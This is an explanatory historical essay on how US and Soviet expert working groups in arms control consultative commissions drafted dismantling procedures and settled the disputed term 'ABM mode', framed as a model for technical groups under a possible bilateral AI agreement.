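# Technical working groups in arms control commissions, and how similar groups could serve a bilateral AI agreement

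## What is a consultative commission, and where do its experts fit in?

A consultative commission is a joint body that governments create by treaty to discuss compliance and agree on how to carry the treaty out. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in 1972 for their first accords on strategic nuclear arms, and three later treaties between Washington and Moscow had their own commissions. The last of these, the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), ended when the New START treaty expired in February 2026.

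Officials, diplomats and generals led the commissions and brought advisers with them. Advisers from both sides met in small working groups to draft texts and work through technical questions for the leaders. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) between the United States and China, or any other two governments, would also raise technical questions, and similar groups could help settle them.

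### Why a treaty needs a body to finish it

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side's defences against long-range missiles: interceptors, their launchers and the associated radars. Article VIII required the two governments to destroy or dismantle whatever exceeded the limits "under agreed procedures", but they had not agreed on any when they signed the treaty in May 1972. They still had to settle how much of a launcher a crew must take apart before it stops counting as a launcher, and how fast the crew must work. The negotiators left those questions to the commission, whose experts took until 1974 to write the rules.

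Doubts about compliance were a separate problem. Each side monitored the other with national technical means (its own satellites, radars and other sensors), but a satellite photograph may not reveal what a new hole in the ground is for. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a declassified hearing with the current and former US commissioners, describes one such case. In 1973, American analysts found silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at Soviet missile sites. If the silos were for missiles, they violated the Interim Agreement, the ABM Treaty's companion accord, which barred new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Soviet side said they were hardened launch-control posts. After further discussions in 1975 and 1976 and more intelligence, the United States accepted this explanation in early 1977 and closed the question.

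Negotiators also knew that technology would change. In Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, they undertook to discuss limits on any future missile defences based on "other physical principles". NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, notes that the SCC was the forum for that discussion.

Both governments saw early that they needed such a body. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a short official history, the idea came up in 1969, in the first session of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), as a way to resolve problems that "would inevitably arise". A nearly identical history that the Senate received in 1979 has "might possibly arise" instead. The earlier wording proved more accurate, since by then Washington had raised eight compliance issues and Moscow at least five.

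Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the commission its tasks, and later treaties borrowed heavily from the list. Within the SCC the two governments were to:

- consider questions about compliance, and related situations that might seem ambiguous;
- provide, voluntarily, information that either side thought necessary for confidence in compliance;
- consider cases of unintended interference with national technical means;
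- consider changes in the strategic situation that bore on the treaty;
- agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems;
- consider proposals to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

The article committed the parties to reach agreement only on dismantling. Its other provisions only had them consider issues or volunteer information. The commission could not find a party at fault or order a remedy. According to the abstract of *SCC: Neglected Arms Control Tool*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985, the commission had no sanctions and could succeed only when political leaders on both sides wanted a solution.

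In practice, the two governments used a narrow part of this mandate. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the commission spent a small fraction of its discussions on compliance disputes and the "overwhelming preponderance" of its time on implementation. Implementation meant procedures, notifications and definitions, and a commissioner needs experts for that kind of work.

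### Two components and four levels of meeting

The two governments established the SCC in a Memorandum of Understanding of 21 December 1972. The memorandum provided for at least two sessions a year, normally in Geneva. Each side would have a commissioner, a deputy commissioner and whatever staff it thought necessary. Each government's team was called a component. According to Buchheim, a component also had an executive secretary, a deputy executive secretary and advisers, and each government decided how many advisers to send and from which fields and agencies.

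The two countries could staff their components differently. In 1976 the US commissioner was Sidney Graybeal of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a civilian who had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missile and space activities. His deputy was Brigadier General Frank Serio of the US Army. The Soviet commissioner was General G. I. Ustinov, and his deputy was Viktor Karpov, a diplomat.

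Everard's thesis on the SCC, *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, says the American advisers came from the State Department, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the arms control agency and the intelligence community. A senior intelligence officer sat with the delegation to advise on what it could reveal without exposing how Washington knew it. Everard describes a smaller Soviet team, made up of the commissioner, his deputy, a few diplomats and cipher specialists, with every position and statement written beforehand in Moscow. That description seems to fit the later 1980s best. If it also held for earlier years, Soviet advisers had little freedom to explore solutions with the Americans in meetings.

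Sessions were long enough for detailed drafting. The dates in the CIA history show that the first eight, between May 1973 and May 1976, lasted from 16 days to 11 weeks. Buchheim described four kinds of contact within them:

| Level | Who took part | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary meeting | Both components, with the commissioners presiding in turn | Formal statements and positions |
| Small meeting | Usually commissioners, deputies and executive secretaries | Less formal discussion, including sensitive questions |
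| Working group | Advisers from both sides | Drafting "and other purposes" |
| Traffic between secretaries | The executive secretaries | Procedural and substantive messages |

The Standing Consultative Commission's Regulations of May 1973 provided the legal basis for involving experts. Each side could invite the advisers and experts it needed to a meeting (paragraph 5), and the commission could set up working groups "to consider and prepare specific matters" (paragraph 6). The Regulations do not specify a working group's size, chair or voting rules. Working groups could prepare matters, but only the commissioners and their governments could reach agreements.

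### How a question travelled

On the American side, a compliance question began with an intelligence report. An interagency group in Washington reviewed the evidence and set out options, and the President decided whether to raise the matter. The group was called the Standing Consultative Commission Working Group, but it had only American members and was separate from the joint working groups in Geneva. Buchheim said that neither he nor the people who worked with him in the commission made those decisions.

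The commissioner then put the question to his Soviet counterpart, with advance notice if possible. If the question required a text or a technical clarification, the two commissioners could refer it to a working group. The experts would return a draft or a list of the points they still disagreed on, and the commissioners would report to their capitals and wait for new instructions. The Regulations and Buchheim's testimony document the individual steps, but the full sequence is an inference from them, because no published minutes record one text's entire path from the experts to signature.

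When the Soviet side raised an issue, Graybeal told the senators, a priority cable went to the top of the US government the same day. His Soviet counterpart hinted that American questions also reached the highest level in Moscow, and preferred to handle the most sensitive ones almost one on one. The President could personally approve instructions to American delegations. In a directive published in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, he approved the delegation's objectives for the third five-year review of the ABM Treaty.

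Officials of different rank signed the final texts. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed the dismantling procedures of July 1974, while the two commissioners signed a supplement in October 1976 on replacing ABM systems. In Graybeal's view, the 1974 procedures bound both countries as firmly as any other international agreement. But the administration did not ask for the Senate's consent, because the procedures added no new limits on weapons, and instead sent them to the relevant committees for information. Experts preparing such a text were therefore working on binding rules that received less political review than the treaty had.

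### The privacy rule

Paragraph 8 of the 1973 Regulations required the commission to conduct its proceedings "in private" and let it publish them only with the express consent of both commissioners. Buchheim said the rule had allowed exchanges that were rather candid and direct by international standards, which he thought was a significant reason for the commission's effectiveness. It also conflicted with the American preference for openness in foreign dealings, and he admitted he had no "complete and perfect reply" to people troubled by that.

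He instead made three practical points: the SCC had worked rather well, the executive branch informed six congressional committees of any specific understandings reached there, and governments customarily negotiate in private, as the SCC was doing, without a time limit. The first point was his judgement of his own institution, and outsiders had little means of checking it. On the second, Senator John Glenn found through questioning that the committees received only a record of the understandings, not minutes of the commission's meetings. Senator Edmund Muskie added that the public is more likely to believe a specific accusation that nobody specifically answers than a general assurance that all is well.

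Graybeal gave a more concrete reason for privacy. It let governments raise and clear up an ambiguous situation without outsiders immediately concluding that there had been a "violation" and that the agreements were failing. The silo case supports him, since an innocent explanation took years to confirm. He also insisted the negotiating record made clear that a Soviet commissioner could not veto a US government decision to publish, although by 1979 no issue had tested this. Moscow cared enough about the rule to raise the privacy of the proceedings as a compliance complaint of its own.

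Secrecy covered results as well as discussions. The 1974 procedures were still secret in 1979, at Soviet request, because they contained detailed definitions. Later commissions let experts argue in private but by default made the agreements they produced public. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, which contains the rules of the START I commission, made the commission's work confidential but not its written agreements, unless the parties decided otherwise. *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives the same rule for New START.

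### Four commissions, 1972 to 2026

| Commission | Treaty | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | ABM Treaty and the first SALT accords | Memorandum of December 1972 | US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, June 2002 |
| Special Verification Commission | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Treaty signed in December 1987 | Treaty ended in August 2019 |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START I | Protocol signed in July 1991 | Treaty expired in December 2009 |
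| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START | Treaty in force from February 2011 | Treaty expired in February 2026 |

Consultative commissions proved durable. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia and the United States in the SCC. The SCC closed its 55th session in August 1997, according to a statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997). The START I commission kept the right to form working groups from any of its members, advisers and experts, and it was still producing agreements in October 2009, weeks before its treaty expired. A cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) contains that month's Agreement 56, on ending the permanent monitoring of the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk.

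A commission can function only as long as its members are willing to meet. Documents in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) show how the BCC ended in stages. By early February 2023, the NATO allies were complaining that Russia had refused to convene a session within the time New START allowed. On 21 February, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. After that, the BCC could no longer even settle how many missile launches a year the two sides would exchange test data on. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, with no successor.

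### How little of the experts' own work is public

The SCC generally told the press only that a session had opened or closed, and the date and place of each meeting. The public learned only a little more about New START's commission. The U.S. Department of State's *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) covers two weeks of meetings in a few lines. It reports that the sides discussed practical issues and agreed on the number of launches for that year's data exchange, but does not mention experts or working groups. Everard quotes the scholar Gloria Duffy as saying that one can sketch the SCC's inner workings only from scattered evidence and participants' recollections.

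According to the CIA history, a Joint Working Group of the two SALT delegations, co-chaired by Graybeal, negotiated the founding Memorandum between 21 November and 21 December 1972 and finished the SCC's Regulations in nine days the following May. The commissioners signed the Regulations on 30 May 1973, at the first official meeting, and later working groups met under them. For most later texts, the public record names only the commission, so the experts' share in them has to be inferred.

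### The AI terms

An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data, in a process called training. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. These computers rely on specialised processors, or chips. A covered chip is one powerful enough to fall under an agreement's rules.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. For example, suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If they run for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw.

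## How did US and Soviet experts write the 1974 rules for dismantling missile launchers?

The SCC's first large task was to write the dismantling rules that the agreements of May 1972 had left open. One set covered missile defences beyond the ABM Treaty's limits. The other covered offensive missiles, because the Interim Agreement let each side replace old launchers with new ones on submarines. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 launchers on submarines, but for each one beyond 740 it had to dismantle an older launcher. It chose to give up launchers for the SS-7 and SS-8, two early land-based missiles. The Soviet side would therefore do the offensive dismantling, and the Americans would try to check it by satellite.

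### Twenty-four weeks of meetings in 55

The joint working group of 1972–73 produced Regulations for the commission that both governments were still using, unamended, in 1979. Once the Regulations were in force, the commission turned to the rules for dismantling missile launchers. The session dates in the CIA history show the pace of this work.

| Session | Dates | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
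| First | 30 May to 5 July 1973 | 5 weeks | Regulations signed, work on procedures begun |
| Second | 25 September to 16 November 1973 | 7 weeks | Joint draft texts |
| Third | 2 April to 19 June 1974 | 11 weeks | Finished procedures, initialled by the commissioners |

The commission was in session for about 24 of the 55 weeks between its opening and the initialling of the rules. Kissinger and Gromyko signed them two weeks later, on 3 July 1974.

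The joint draft texts are dated the last day of the second session. A joint draft sets out the wording both sides accept and puts their rival versions of everything else in brackets. The delegations then took the drafts home for nearly 20 weeks, the longest break in the process, but the US government still had not decided what it wanted by the end of it.

### Sixteen days without instructions

Graybeal had no instructions when the third session opened. On 9 April, Jan Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Kissinger's staff warned Kissinger that the Soviets were ready to discuss substance and that the American silence was "something of an embarrassment". They repeated the warning on 15 April. The National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission, Geneva, April 2, 1974* (1974), or NSDM 252, went out on 18 April with the President's approval.

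The delay seems to have come mostly from a lack of attention from top officials. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt described the issues as "not terribly contentious" within the government and thought the Secretary of Defense probably did not know about them. The delay mattered because they expected the Soviets to start dismantling launchers within eight or nine months. Without agreed rules by then, Washington would have to accept whatever methods Moscow chose or start an unnecessary dispute. They also wanted a finished text for the Moscow summit that summer.

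The instructions accepted the November drafts as the basis for negotiation and let Graybeal adjust their wording. On the open points they gave him varying amounts of freedom:

- He was to give priority to wrecking the launch pads at "soft" sites (unprotected sites above ground), to destroying the headworks at the top of each silo, and to the American proposals on submarines.
- He could drop a proposal to let either side sink old submarines in international waters, if the Soviets refused to announce a sinking beforehand. He could also drop a definition of a "modern" submarine missile.
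- He had to ask Washington again if, after several weeks, the Soviets still refused to give advance notice of replacements, or to promise that they would not use what remained of a launch site for intercontinental missiles.

### What the working groups did

The declassified minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) for the third session name two joint working groups. The Americans wrote the minutes and Graybeal approved them, so they give one side's account. On 3 May the commissioners set up a group on "naval matters" under their deputies, Karpov and Brigadier General William Georgi. It had to work out how to dismantle a missile submarine and what the terms for its parts meant.

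One of its meetings, on 21 May, lasted an hour and forty minutes. Colonel FitzGerald, the American executive secretary, stood in for Georgi and brought four advisers, two of them naval officers. Karpov read a prepared comment on an American draft, and FitzGerald replied with a prepared history of the previous two weeks. Karpov called the history accurate and asked what it meant for their effort to agree on procedures. FitzGerald answered with a proverb, "Repetition is the mother of learning", and explained that the Americans thought they had made the more recent concessions. Karpov did not accept that it was now up to the Soviets alone, but he handed over a new Soviet text. Soviet statements were prepared in advance, as Everard describes, but the two men could also argue without a script and exchange drafts at the table.

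By 28 May the group had defined "sail", "fairwater", "superstructure" and "launch tube". The definitions mattered because one permitted method let the owner keep an older submarine at sea. Workers would cut out its launch tubes together with the fairwater (the casing around the tops of the tubes) and the pieces of hull that the tubes passed through. Without an agreed definition of "fairwater", it would have been unclear how much of the submarine they had to remove. The commissioners initialled the definitions and entered them in the commission's records as an internal document.

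Notification was harder to agree on, because the Americans wanted to hear about replacements in advance and the Soviets refused on principle. On 28 May Graybeal complained that the Soviets would not discuss the substance, and then withdrew every demand that they could read as requiring advance notice. Ustinov proposed a second working group, again under Georgi and Karpov, to settle the wording. Graybeal hesitated and suggested that he and Ustinov might settle it themselves, but the group went ahead and finished on 3 June.

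The group needed only six days because Graybeal had made the main concession before it met. The experts just had to decide which numbers each side would report and when, which they could settle quickly. At the closing meeting, Ustinov said the commission had agreed on submarines and notification "precisely due to" the two deputies' cooperation. Closing speeches are customarily generous, but his remark and the dates in the minutes are still firmer evidence of a working group's contribution than the public record offers for most SCC texts.

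### One sentence, settled at eleven at night

On 5 June the commissioners exchanged full drafts, having agreed on everything except where workers could dismantle a replaced submarine. The American version required major shipyards in designated areas, while the Soviet version required only designated areas. The minutes do not record why the Americans preferred shipyards, but a satellite can watch a few known shipyards more easily than a stretch of coast.

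Both sides sent the drafts to their capitals for review. On 17 June Ustinov told Graybeal that he was expecting instructions "from hour to hour". Washington had told Graybeal to initial the documents by the next day if possible and then fly home.

Karpov telephoned at 10.30 p.m. on 18 June, and half an hour later the Americans were at the Soviet mission. Ustinov read out Moscow's sentence, which allowed replaced submarines to be dismantled only at "plants (shipyards)" that built and repaired submarines, on the Soviet Union's northern and Pacific coasts and on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts of the continental United States. Moscow had accepted the shipyards and named coasts instead of "designated areas".

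Graybeal accepted the sentence in principle but asked to add "or destruction" after "dismantling". The rest of the procedures referred to "dismantling or destruction", so without the addition a government that destroyed a submarine outright might have claimed that it could do so anywhere. Graybeal also confirmed that "plants" meant the same as the American "major shipyards", and stated for the record that the Atlantic coast included the Gulf of Mexico. Ustinov agreed to the addition immediately, so he evidently had authority to accept a small change, although he had waited thirteen days for the sentence itself.

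Staff on both sides then typed the last pages and checked the English against the Russian. The final meeting began at 2.15 a.m. and ended an hour later with champagne. The two sides agreed to tell the press about a one-hour meeting on 18 June and a two-hour meeting on 19 June, without saying what time either took place, so that nobody would speculate about why they had rushed.

### A launcher should take as long to restore as to build

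The commissioners put general guidelines in a protocol and the detailed steps in an attachment. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof*, which covers ABM systems, every dismantling procedure had to meet four conditions:

- nobody could still use the equipment for missile defence;
- the other side could detect any reactivation with its national technical means;
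- reactivation would not take "substantially less" time than new construction;
- the work would go ahead without unreasonable delay.

The protocol on offensive arms has the same conditions for missile launchers.

The third condition is the test that guided the design of the rules. A government that wants to break a limit can always build a new launcher. If restoring an old one takes about as long, and satellites can see either kind of work, the remains of the old launcher give that government no advantage. This kept the experts' job manageable, because they could ask how much time destroying each part would add to a restoration instead of demanding the removal of every trace.

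Washington had used this reasoning in April, when its agencies disagreed about the underground bunkers from which crews controlled the old silos. Staff in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the Soviets to destroy them, but the arms control agency, the CIA and the State Department did not. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt sided with the second group, arguing that destroying the bunkers would be expensive for the Soviets and would not lengthen the time they needed to reactivate a site. The final text follows that advice. It requires crews to wreck the control bunkers at soft sites but does not mention bunkers in its rules for silos.

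The test is imprecise because the protocol does not define "substantially less". Officials later restated the test in ways that changed its meaning. A State Department report of July 1979, printed with the hearing of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, describes reactivation as taking "substantially more time" than new construction, which is a stricter rule than the two sides had signed. The vagueness did little harm because crews followed the list of physical steps and did not have to apply the test themselves.

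### The five parts of a procedure

Each finished procedure identifies an object, lists physical steps, describes an end state, sets a deadline and requires a notification. The *Procedures Governing Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems* and the rules for old missile silos both follow this pattern, though the negotiators did not use these labels.

| Part | Surplus ABM silo at a test range | Unfinished ABM site at Malmstrom, Montana | Old missile silo replaced by submarine launchers |
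|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Any silo launcher above the treaty's limit of 15 launchers at test ranges | Part-built radar buildings and launcher foundations | A silo launcher of a type deployed before 1964 |
| Physical steps | Destroy the surface structures and headworks; remove the launch rails | Cut off the reinforcing rods; cover the foundations; level the ground; remove materials | Remove missiles, warheads and equipment; dismantle or destroy doors, door rails, gas ducts, launch tube and headworks |
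| End state | Unusable; owner may fill it with earth after six months | Buildings with walls begun stay uncovered for six months | Silo stays open for six months; owner may then fill it |
| Deadline | Finish within three months of starting | Start within six months of agreement | Finish within four months of the new submarine's first sea trials |
| Notification | Twice a year, in the SCC | On completion, in the SCC | Twice a year, in the SCC |

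Many of the details make sense only if the other side was checking by satellite. The six months of exposure gave satellites time to photograph an open silo despite cloud and winter conditions, although that purpose does not appear in the texts. At soft sites, crews had to destroy a circle of the launch pad at least 20 metres across, which an analyst could measure on a photograph.

The four-month deadline needed a starting date that both governments could observe, so the experts used the start of the new submarine's sea trials. Trials began on the day the submarine first moved under its own power away from the port where it was built or fitted out, and dismantling had to start by that day. For older submarines whose launchers were being replaced, the deadline was six months after the new submarine's trials began, and their launch-tube hatches had to stay open throughout the work.

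The experts fitted the Malmstrom rule closely to the site. In May 1972 the United States was building missile defences in two areas to protect its missile silos, and the treaty allowed only one. It immediately stopped work at Malmstrom, one of the two, leaving bare foundations and some half-built walls. The instruction to cut off the reinforcing rods probably follows from the design test, since builders extend a concrete wall by joining new steel to the rods that stick out of it.

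The Americans finished dismantling the site by 1 May 1974, two months before the procedures entered into force, and reported this to the SCC late that year. The Soviets later asked whether one detail complied with the rules. The Americans showed them photographs of the site before and after the work, which apparently settled the question.

The Soviets had a similar problem at their ABM test range. They had dismantled several surplus launchers in 1972, before the rules existed. After July 1974 they reported that they had followed the procedures, but American intelligence found that this was not quite true for several launchers. Washington conceded that reactivating them would have no strategic value, but it complained about the inaccurate report because it wanted future reports to be exact. Both governments had acted early and in apparent good faith, and each then had to defend its work under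 rules written after the work began.

### "About 80 percent"

In 1979 Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the United States had obtained "about 80 percent" of what it first asked for in the procedures. He was speaking from memory about his own negotiation and did not explain how he had counted. Comparing the April 1974 instructions with the final text provides a partial check on his figure.

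| American aim in April 1974 | Final text |
|---|---|
| Wreck the launch pad at soft sites | Obtained |
| Destroy silo headworks | Obtained |
| Define a modern submarine missile | Obtained |
| No further use of old sites for intercontinental missiles | Obtained |
| Option to sink old submarines | Absent |
| Advance notice of replacements | Absent |

The score broadly supports him, but it counts all the points equally. According to Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, advance notice was the one issue on which the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs had taken a strong stand, and the United States won no concessions on it. The Soviets conceded mostly on physical details. Graybeal also pointed out that the Americans were free to propose rigorous steps because the Soviets would have to carry them out.

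Some of what he wanted went into the record but not the procedure. His instructions required that if workers removed a submarine's missile section, any replacement be significantly shorter. He stated this as an understanding on 28 May, in almost the same words.

### The missed deadline of 1976

The first serious test came when new Soviet submarines began going to sea faster than crews dismantled the old launchers. *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976), a top-secret assessment by the Steering Group on Monitoring Strategic Arms Limitations for the Director of Central Intelligence, found that the Soviets should have fully dismantled 51 launchers by about 1 March 1976 but had finished eight.

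Washington decided to raise the matter in the SCC, whose next session opened on 29 March, but the Soviets raised it first. In early April they admitted that they had missed the deadline for 41 launchers, by their own count, and promised to finish by 1 June. Graybeal recalled that they gave technical reasons for the delay. They also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the work was complete. This was a good remedy because each new submarine would have added to the backlog.

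On 1 June the Soviets reported that they had dismantled all 51 launchers according to the procedures. In its 1979 report, the State Department accepted that they had met both conditions. But according to the intelligence assessment dated 29 October 1976, the number due had risen to 67 by early October, and analysts could confirm that at least 39 met the procedures in full. At the sites of another 20, crews had essentially finished but had left behind equipment or dismantled parts that the rules required them to remove. If the analysts were right, the June report described the launchers' condition accurately but overstated how strictly the Soviets had complied. Graybeal's later statement to the senators that the Soviets had met the four-month limit ever since also seems overstated.

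These leftovers were a drawback of precise rules, because satellites and analysts had to keep checking sites that could no longer launch anything. Graybeal, who had negotiated the rules, told the senators that watching every detail of almost completely dismantled sites was a poor use of intelligence resources. But the detailed list also let the Americans point to a specific failure and showed the Soviets how to correct it.

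Three years later, people still disagreed about whether the Soviets had broken the treaty itself. The columnist Jack Anderson wrote in September 1979 that they had exceeded the limit of 740 and lied about the repair, and Senator Frank Church read his column to the witnesses at the hearing. Raymond McCrory, who ran the CIA's support staff for the arms talks, replied that passing 740 was not itself a violation. When the Soviets passed it in 1975, they had already begun to dismantle 34 older launchers in compensation. They would have breached the Interim Agreement only by having more operational launchers than it allowed, and he had no evidence that they ever had.

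Senator Muskie, not satisfied, argued that the procedures defined what the agreement required, and asked whether failing to follow them was therefore at least a technical breach. McCrory said he was not a lawyer. Graybeal called the episode a clear violation of the procedures, the only one he knew of, and repeated that they were legally binding. He did not think the Soviets had kept too many working launchers.

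Muskie had a reasonable legal point. The 1972 agreement called for dismantling under agreed procedures, so a government that ignored them broke a binding promise even if it stayed below the numerical limit. But the limit was meant to restrain working missiles, and by the American account the late launchers did not work. The design test helps explain why both sides could treat the failure as a problem to fix. Once a crew had removed a launcher's essential parts, a delay in clearing the rest of the site gave the Soviets little military advantage.

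### Rules for replacing what the treaty allowed

The 1974 ABM procedures covered only surplus equipment. The treaty also let each side modernise the defences it kept, and a 1974 amendment let each side move its one remaining defended area once. The SCC agreed in September 1974 to begin work on rules for both, and the commissioners signed the rules in October 1976. This took about 25 months, roughly twice as long as the first procedures, though from early 1975 the commission was also dealing with compliance disputes.

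The *Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems* define which launcher counts against the limit during a replacement, when the old launcher and its successor may both be incomplete. The experts based the rules on events that satellites could see. A new launcher counts once construction goes beyond digging. An old silo launcher stops counting once crews have removed its surface parts and door and wrecked the headworks, and work on the new launcher may not begin until then.

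The later rules were also more exact about some physical steps. In 1974, crews at a test range had to make a silo "unusable". Under the later rules, they had to destroy its concrete to a depth of at least five metres and leave the shaft open for six months. They had three months to finish dismantling a launcher and a year to finish dismantling a radar.

The rules for moving a defended area also require advance notice, which the Americans had failed to get for offensive missiles. Before construction starts, the government moving the area has to tell the other side when work will begin and give the new area's direction and distance from the old one. Until it has dismantled half of the old launchers, it may start building no more than half of the launchers allowed at the new site.

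## How did the experts handle a disputed technical term, and where did they fail?

The 1974 dismantling rules dealt with objects that a crew could cut up and a satellite could photograph. Article VI of the ABM Treaty gave the commission a harder problem. Each side promised not to give its non-ABM missiles, launchers and radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The negotiators spelled out other radar limits in great detail but never agreed on what this phrase meant.

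In 1972 the United States issued its own definition of "ABM mode", which the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) summarises. Under this definition, a radar was in an ABM mode if it took measurements on a target re-entering the atmosphere like a strategic warhead, or in conjunction with the test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same test range. Washington exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation, which means recording how a test goes. The Soviet delegation agreed that the treaty did not limit such radars, according to the 1972 statements published by the Federation of American Scientists. It did not accept the rest of the American definition.

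### An air-defence radar at a missile-defence range

The SA-5 was a long-range Soviet anti-aircraft missile. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw one of its radars operating during ABM tests at Sary Shagan, the Soviet missile-defence range in Kazakhstan. If Soviet engineers could adapt their very large air-defence network to stop warheads, they might create the nationwide missile defence that the treaty banned. Graybeal ranked this first among the eight American compliance issues he listed for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations.

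Tracking a warhead is much harder than tracking an aircraft. A jet bomber flies at about 250 metres a second, while the warhead of an intercontinental missile travels at about 7 kilometres a second. From 300 kilometres away, the bomber would arrive in 20 minutes and the warhead in 43 seconds.

The warhead also reflects much less of the radar's signal. Because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a radar's detection range R depends on the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section σ, a measure of how strongly it reflects:

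R ∝ σ<sup>1/4</sup>

If a warhead reflects a thousandth as much radar energy as a bomber, a radar that detects the bomber at 300 kilometres will detect the warhead at only about 53, less than eight seconds before it arrives. An ABM radar must therefore be far more powerful, or be pointed at the target by another radar that has already found it. Its computers use a few measurements to calculate where gravity and air resistance will take the warhead, then direct an interceptor there. An aircraft is slower but can turn at any time, so an air-defence crew has to keep correcting its aim.

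Engineers who wanted to adapt an air-defence radar for missile defence would need recordings of real warheads coming down. They could collect these at a test range without firing any air-defence missiles, and to outside observers the work would look much like range safety. American analysts could therefore see that the radar was on, but not why. A 1978 US government report concluded that the Soviets would need much more testing, of a significantly different form, before the SA-5 could work as a missile defence.

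The United States raised the matter in the SCC in early 1975, after calling a special session on compliance. The Soviets soon stopped the activity, but the two sides still had no common definition.

### The Agreed Statement of 1978

On 1 November 1978, Buchheim and Ustinov initialled an Agreed Statement that defined the disputed term. No published source mentions a working group behind it, though its detail suggests that radar specialists did much of the drafting.

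As the US government later described the main criterion, a radar is in an ABM mode if it tracks and guides an ABM interceptor, or if it tracks a strategic missile while an ABM radar is tracking and guiding an interceptor. Tracking a strategic missile is not enough by itself. This criterion was narrower than the American definition of 1972, which covered almost any measurement during an ABM test, but the Soviets had now accepted the narrower version.

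Paragraph 6 of the statement's second section exempted radars that a government built and used only as instrumentation. That exemption alone would have left a large loophole, because a government could claim that almost any radar was for instrumentation. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) therefore set out where each kind of radar could be located. The rules depended partly on whether the radar was a phased array, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning its antenna.

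| Instrumentation radar | Permitted location |
|---|---|
| Phased array with a potential above three million | ABM test ranges only |
| Phased array with a potential of three million or less that measures strategic missiles | ABM test ranges, or places to which strategic missiles fly in tests |
| Phased array with a potential of three million or less that does not measure strategic missiles | Anywhere |
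| Any other radar | Anywhere |

A radar's potential is its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. An antenna of 300 square metres that emits 10 kilowatts on average has a potential of three million, the figure in the 1972 agreed statements. Potential is a sensible measure because it largely determines how well a radar can search the sky. Other things being equal, doubling the search range takes sixteen times the potential. Satellites can photograph an antenna and its location, so the other side could check much of this rule without knowing what the operators intended.

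Paragraph 7 dealt with radars that normally track missiles, which Buchheim listed as ABM radars, early-warning radars, instrumentation radars and those that track objects in space or serve as national technical means. For every other radar, he distinguished tracking a missile from having one pass through the field of view. If a missile only passed through, neither side had grounds to allege an ABM test. This protected air-defence crews who happened to be on duty during a launch, but whether a radar tracked the missile depended on what its crew did with the echo, which outsiders can rarely see. The two sides agreed to bring doubts about individual radars to the SCC.

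Under Paragraph 8, once a government had tested a type of radar in an ABM mode, it could deploy that type only at permitted ABM sites and test ranges, whatever it used the radar for. This summary comes from Reagan's instructions for the 1988 treaty review, *National Security Decision Directive 313* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

The statement's third section dealt directly with the events at Sary Shagan. The two governments agreed not to test air-defence and ABM components at the same time at the same range. They also agreed not to use air-defence radars as instrumentation for measuring strategic missiles.

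*Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978) repeated Buchheim's text word for word. Both men called their statements part of the general understanding between the two governments and applied the new rules from that day. The 1972 definition had lacked this mutual commitment.

### A rule about timing

The ban on simultaneous testing still required a judgement about purpose. If an air-defence radar was on during an ABM launch, its owner could say nobody was testing it. The Soviets later used air-defence radars at Sary Shagan somewhat differently, and the United States again asked for an explanation.

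The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), which the commissioners signed on 6 June, replaced that judgement with a rule about timing. While air-defence components are operating at an ABM test range for any reason, their owner may not launch strategic missiles towards the range or ABM interceptors from it.

The drafters allowed one exception. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft appears unexpectedly during a launch, the crew may switch on its air defences. The government must then notify the other side within thirty days and describe what happened. It can also volunteer more information or discuss the incident in the SCC.

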